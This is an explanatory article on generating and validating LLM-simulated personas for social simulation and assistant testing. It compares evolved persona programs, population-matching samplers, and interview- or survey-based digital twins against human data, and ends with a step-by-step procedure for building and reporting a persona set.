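To score a program, the team needed questions for the personas to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 questionnaires on subjects that included American conspiracy theories, job losses to AI in 2035 and the beliefs of Viking warriors. The team kept ten of them for the final test. Each persona answers every question separately, with its memory reset in between, and its average score on each axis gives its position in a space of possible people. Six measures then describe how well the personas fill that space:

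- Coverage is the share of the space that lies near at least one persona.
- Convex hull volume is the size of the smallest shape without dents that contains all the personas.
- Average pairwise distance shows how far apart the personas are overall.
- Minimum pairwise distance reveals near-duplicates.
- Dispersion is the radius of the largest empty region.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, compares the personas with an evenly spread set of points.

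A program that maximized only the hull volume could place a few extreme personas at the corners and leave the middle empty. Using several measures makes that harder.

The search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program and keeps the versions that score best. Over 500 rounds, Gemini 2.5 Pro tried changes such as asking for personas at the extremes of each axis, or replacing childhood memories with core beliefs. One of its standing instructions was to suggest a crazy idea. The search took about three days and 25 million calls to Gemma 3 27B, the model that wrote and played the personas, but the finished programs take little compute to run.

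The table compares the best program with four alternatives: a program that Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote for diversity, random draws from NVIDIA's US personas, the standard generator in DeepMind's Concordia simulation software, and personas that consist only of a name.

| | Coverage, 25 personas | Coverage, 100 personas | Coverage of real people | KL divergence from real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 0.82 | 0.59 | 62.9% | 0.99 |
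| Claude's program | 0.65 | 0.52 | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron-Personas | 0.73 | 0.31 | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Concordia | 0.49 | 0.42 | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| Name only | 0.44 | 0.23 | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The first two columns come from the ten test questionnaires. An evenly spread set would score about 0.99 at either size, because the definition of "near" becomes stricter as the set grows.

The evolved program outperforms Nemotron with both 25 and 100 personas, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. The average distance between Nemotron personas fell from 2.56 in the 25-persona test to 0.90 in the 100-persona test. Drawing more people at random from a fixed collection should leave that average about the same, so something else probably changed between the two tests. Paglieri and colleagues did not repeat the tests to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

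### How realistic is the added variety?

The last two columns of the table come from a comparison with human data. For each method, 100 personas filled in the Big Five Inventory, a standard personality questionnaire, and the team compared their answers with those of 1,000 real people who had taken it online. The evolved personas came close to more of the real respondents than any other set, and 98% of them stayed within the range of human answers. Their distribution was also the closest to the human one, although the search had rewarded an even spread rather than similarity to humans.

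Paglieri and colleagues conclude that coverage and density matching do not conflict. A safer conclusion is that the other sets were so tightly clustered that spreading the personas out moved them towards the human distribution. Most people score near the middle on most personality traits, so an evenly spread set would match the human distribution less well than a set that already varied as much as people do.

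The test also favoured the evolved program in two ways. The Big Five Inventory was one of four examples given to Gemini for writing the 50 questionnaires, so the search used similar material, though never the inventory itself. The program also takes a questionnaire's axes as input, so it was presumably given the Big Five traits to vary, whereas NVIDIA wrote its personas for general use. There is no score for 100 real people, so it is unclear how far 62.9% is from a good result. A deliberately spread-out set might even score higher than a random sample of people, who would cluster around common answers.

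A more basic problem is that Gemma both wrote and played the evolved personas, and it may be unusually good at following its own descriptions. Coverage was 0.75 when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Gemma and 0.81 when Qwen 3.5 27B did, so the program does not depend on Gemma. But each replacement apparently also wrote and played the personas. A stricter test would have one model write the personas and another play them.

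A persona's profile can directly determine its answers. One of the printed personas, Elias, is a former union electrician who lost his work to automation. His profile gives his "AGI Threat Appraisal" as 0.91, and this is one of the two axes on which the questionnaire then scores him. The simulator model only has to turn that number into agreement with statements about the threat of AI. Real people have no such number, and two or three axes leave out most of the ways they differ.

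The team also tried two tasks without fixed answers, telling jokes and dealing with another driver after a car crash. Personas from the other methods stayed polite even when a distracted driver had badly damaged their car. Some evolved personas were equally considerate, but others argued until one demanded the police. Argumentative personas are useful for stress tests because polite ones reveal little about how an assistant handles angry users. Paglieri and colleagues caution that measures of variety in free text are noisy, partly because they can count differences in style as differences in meaning.

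### Selecting personas that answer like a population

In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) developed a method for density matching. They began with posts from Reddit, Twitter and blogs, kept authors with at least six suitable posts, and had Llama 3.3 70B summarize each author in up to 100 words. They used another model call to score the summaries and removed about a quarter, leaving 160,409 personas. A simulator model then answered a 50-question Big Five questionnaire as each persona. The target for matching was the answers of about a million real people who had taken the same questionnaire online.

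The sampler first calculates a ratio for each persona,

w(x) = r_human(x) / r_persona(x),

where x is the persona's set of answers and the two r's estimate how common such answers are among people and among personas. If a pattern of very agreeable answers makes up 10% of the human data and 40% of the personas, the ratio is 0.25. The sampler discards the 30% of personas with the lowest ratios. Ordinary importance sampling would instead draw each persona with a probability proportional to its ratio, but here the ratio only decides who stays in the pool.

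The second stage uses optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Matching a persona to a real person costs the sum of the squared differences between their answers, with a weight for each question. The algorithm spreads the matches so that every persona and every person counts equally, then calculates c_i, the average cost of persona i's matches. Finally, it draws personas with probabilities

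p_i ∝ exp(−c_i / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the draw favour low-cost personas more strongly. People with unusual answers have fewer close neighbours, so personas like them may have higher costs and appear less often than they should. The overall distances that Hu and colleagues report would not reveal a small loss of this kind.

They compared the method with two samplers from SocioVerse, an earlier simulation system. One uses raking, and the other draws from a known joint distribution of a few attributes. The table gives distances from the human answers with Qwen2.5-72B as the simulator. The Wasserstein distance is an average over single traits, while the Fréchet distance compares the averages of all the traits and how the traits vary together.

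| Sampler | Wasserstein distance | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.222 | 0.462 |
| Raking | 0.206 | 0.368 |
| Joint distribution | 0.199 | 0.345 |
| Ratio only | 0.183 | 0.324 |
| Ratio, then optimal transport | 0.162 | 0.286 |

These scores come from the questionnaire that the method used to choose the personas. Hu and colleagues also tested the method on three other questionnaires, about grit, concern for future consequences and traits associated with firstborn children. On these, the average error over four distance measures was only about 5% lower with the full method (0.226) than with random selection (0.239). The corresponding reduction on the Big Five questionnaire, across three simulator models, was 29%.

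On the new questionnaires, the source of the personas mattered much more than how they were selected. The best existing persona set in the comparison had an average error of 0.337, so about nine tenths of the improvement over it came from using personas based on real people's posts, before any selection. The sampler also helped when Hu and colleagues applied it to Nemotron-Personas, but not enough to match a random draw from the social media personas. On the firstborn questionnaire, it lowered Nemotron's Fréchet distance from 0.96 to 0.88, while the random draw scored 0.46.

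Selecting personas by their answers also mixes up errors in the profiles with errors in the simulator. If a simulator model makes everyone too agreeable, the sampler can compensate by choosing too many profiles of quarrelsome people, and the answers will then look right. A different simulator might play the same profiles more accurately and produce a population that is too hostile. The choice of simulator matters, since the Fréchet distance for the same Nemotron personas was 0.83 with Qwen2.5-72B and 0.70 with GPT-5.5. Researchers should therefore check the profiles separately and repeat the selection when they change the simulator.

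The method can also adapt the set to a particular group by finding suitable personas and having a language model rewrite them. In one example, an active young woman from a town in Canada becomes Alex, a 16-year-old Californian on her school's track team. This worked well for US high-school students, reducing the Fréchet distance from 8.9 to 2.5, but for East Asia the distance fell only from 20.6 to 19.5. Human annotators found possible stereotypes or other unsupported additions in 9 of 210 rewritten personas.

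### The limits of reweighting

Sampling and weighting can change how much each persona counts, but they can't add a kind of person who is missing from the pool. Hu and colleagues' pool, for example, has no personas for people who never post online. The researchers also acknowledge that removing harmful posts can leave too little adversity and social tension in the set, and reweighting can't restore a hardship that the filter removed entirely.

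A type that is present but rare causes a different problem. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 personas represent a group that makes up a fifth of the population. The correct weights give each of the 20 a share of 0.2/20 = 1% and each of the other 980 a share of 0.8/980, or about 0.08%. The total is right, but a few personas now have a large influence on it. The effective sample size measures the cost:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1 / (20 × 0.01² + 980 × 0.000816²) ≈ 377.

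A simple percentage from this set is therefore about as precise as one from 377 equally weighted people, and its margin of error grows from about 3 points to 5. The margin of error for the group itself is still 22 points, because the group has only 20 members, whatever their weight.

The effective sample size is 377 only if the 20 personas answer independently. If the simulator model gave all 20 the same answer to every question, they would count as one person with a fifth of the total weight, and the effective sample size would fall to about 25. Writing 200 varied personas from the group would be much better than giving 20 a large weight.

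Paglieri and colleagues suggest covering the full range of people first and resampling later to match any population. This avoids missing types of people but can waste most of the set. For example, if five independent traits each occur in 20% of people, a set that covers all 32 combinations evenly gives each trait to half its personas. Weighting 1,000 such personas back to the real proportions leaves an effective sample of about 215. With ten traits, it would be about 46. A researcher who needs both coverage and accurate estimates may do better to build one set matched to the population for estimates and a separate set of rare users for stress tests.

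Weighting also doesn't change each persona's answers, which is why it did so little for Jang and colleagues' Korean personas. Techniques such as Verbalized Sampling change the answers but don't add information about which person holds which view, and that information has to come from real people.

### Building personas from real individuals

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited 1,052 US adults to match the population on age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, following a script on life history and views on society and asking its own follow-up questions. The transcripts average about 6,500 words. Participants also completed surveys, personality tests and economic games with real money, then repeated these measures two weeks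 later.

The original version reported that simulations based on these interviews predicted people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The team has since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5 and added simpler methods for comparison. The table shows how often each method chose a participant's exact answer on 150 General Social Survey questions that did not appear in the profile. The last column places each method on a scale where 0 is the result of giving everyone the most common answer and 100 is people's own consistency.

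| Method | Correct answers | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0 |
| Paragraph written by the participant | 59.7% | 2 |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 50 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67 |
| Smaller model fine-tuned on both | 75.2% | 79 |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100 |

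The scale matters because the usual way of reporting such results, dividing by people's own consistency, makes weak methods look good. Giving everyone the same answer would score 75% by that measure. The result for self-written paragraphs is also evidence against short personas, because even when real people described themselves, the model predicted their answers hardly better than someone who knew nothing about them.

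Richer profiles also made the population as a whole more realistic. Compared with demographic profiles, the interview and survey answers together removed 57% of the missing variation and 60% of the excess correlation between answers. They did not help with the economic games, where the simulated people were still more rational than the real ones. The fine-tuned model did best overall, but it had learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. When researchers have such answers, they may not need a language model, since a standard statistical method reached 72.6% without one.

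Survey answers are cheaper to collect than interviews. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, published the large set of survey answers that Xiao and colleagues used for their human comparison. Each participant received $37 for answering 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects, which took about two and a half hours. Other researchers can use these answers to build digital twins. A digital twin, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines it, is built from one person's real answers and has to answer new questions as that person would. In the first tests, the twins were 72% accurate, compared with 82% for people who repeated the same tasks.

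Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then gave the twins a harder test by inviting the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies. GPT-4.1 answered as each twin. The studies had 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so answering 6 instead of 5 on a 1-to-7 scale scores 0.83. The correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also gave higher answers.

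| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with GPT-4.1's answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from hundreds of a person's answers were no more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. Their correlation was higher, at 0.20, but that corresponds to only about 4% of the variation between people, compared with 2% for demographics. Some of the remaining variation is unpredictable, since people don't always repeat their own answers. The twins also varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those GPT-4.1 gave without any profile than to those of the people they represented.

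Accuracy can stay the same while correlation rises. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might both answer 3, and full twins 3 and 5. Every answer is wrong by one point, but only the twins show who feels less in control. This can help studies that need to rank people, but not those that need their actual answers. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly points out that when models predict personality scores from people's writing, low average error does not show that they have captured the individual, because many models' predictions stay close to typical scores.

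Park and colleagues got much better results. Their best prompted simulations had a correlation of 0.64 with participants on questions with ordered answers, although their method of calculating it tends to give higher values. A newer model probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1's best correlation of 0.23. The difference in questions probably matters more. Park and colleagues asked about subjects such as politics, religion and family, and their survey profiles included other answers from the same survey, though they removed questions that overlapped too closely with the profiles. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study had to react to unfamiliar articles, products and experiments, which is closer to testing an AI assistant.

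Researchers who need only group totals can sometimes do without individual records. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system trained without interviews or individual data. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a statistical model based on demographics. Such a system can help estimate how groups answer a survey, but it doesn't provide individual users for an assistant to talk to.

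Using real people doesn't guarantee coverage either. Even a sample of 1,052 people can miss rare groups, and a sample of any size will leave out people who never agree to a two-hour interview. Interviews and long surveys are therefore best suited to the matched set, while researchers can use a program like the evolved one to identify rare kinds of users to look for.

### A procedure for building a set

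The following steps extend Batzner and colleagues' reporting checklist with tests of how the personas behave.

1. **Name the population and the use.** State the group, place and date, and whether the set should match proportions or cover rare users. "Adults in South Korea in April 2026, to estimate support for a policy" is specific enough to check. "Diverse users" is not.

2. **Check combinations of attributes.** Choose the combinations that could affect the result and compare them with official tables, within groups as well as overall. For an assistant that gives career advice, occupation by sex matters more than province by age. If a needed type is missing, add new personas before calculating weights.

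3. **Check behaviour against people.** Ask a sample from the named population some of the same questions, and repeat a few of them later to measure consistency. Compare the spread of answers and the correlations between them, as well as the averages. Include the simple baselines that Park and Peng used: the most common answer, no profile, and demographics only. If the full personas do not beat these, the extra detail isn't helping. Use different models to write and play the personas, or at least test a second simulator.

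4. **Report subgroups.** Give the number of personas, the effective sample size and the error for each group. Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. In Hu and colleagues' tests on North American survey data, every persona set had larger errors for women than for men. An overall score would have hidden both results.

5. **Publish the set.** Include the profiles, weights, prompts, model versions and simulated answers, so that others can repeat the checks when the population or the simulator changes. Interview transcripts may be too private to release, and Peng and colleagues note that this made the original interview study hard to evaluate. In that case, researchers can publish the questions and summary results and let others submit methods for testing on the private data.
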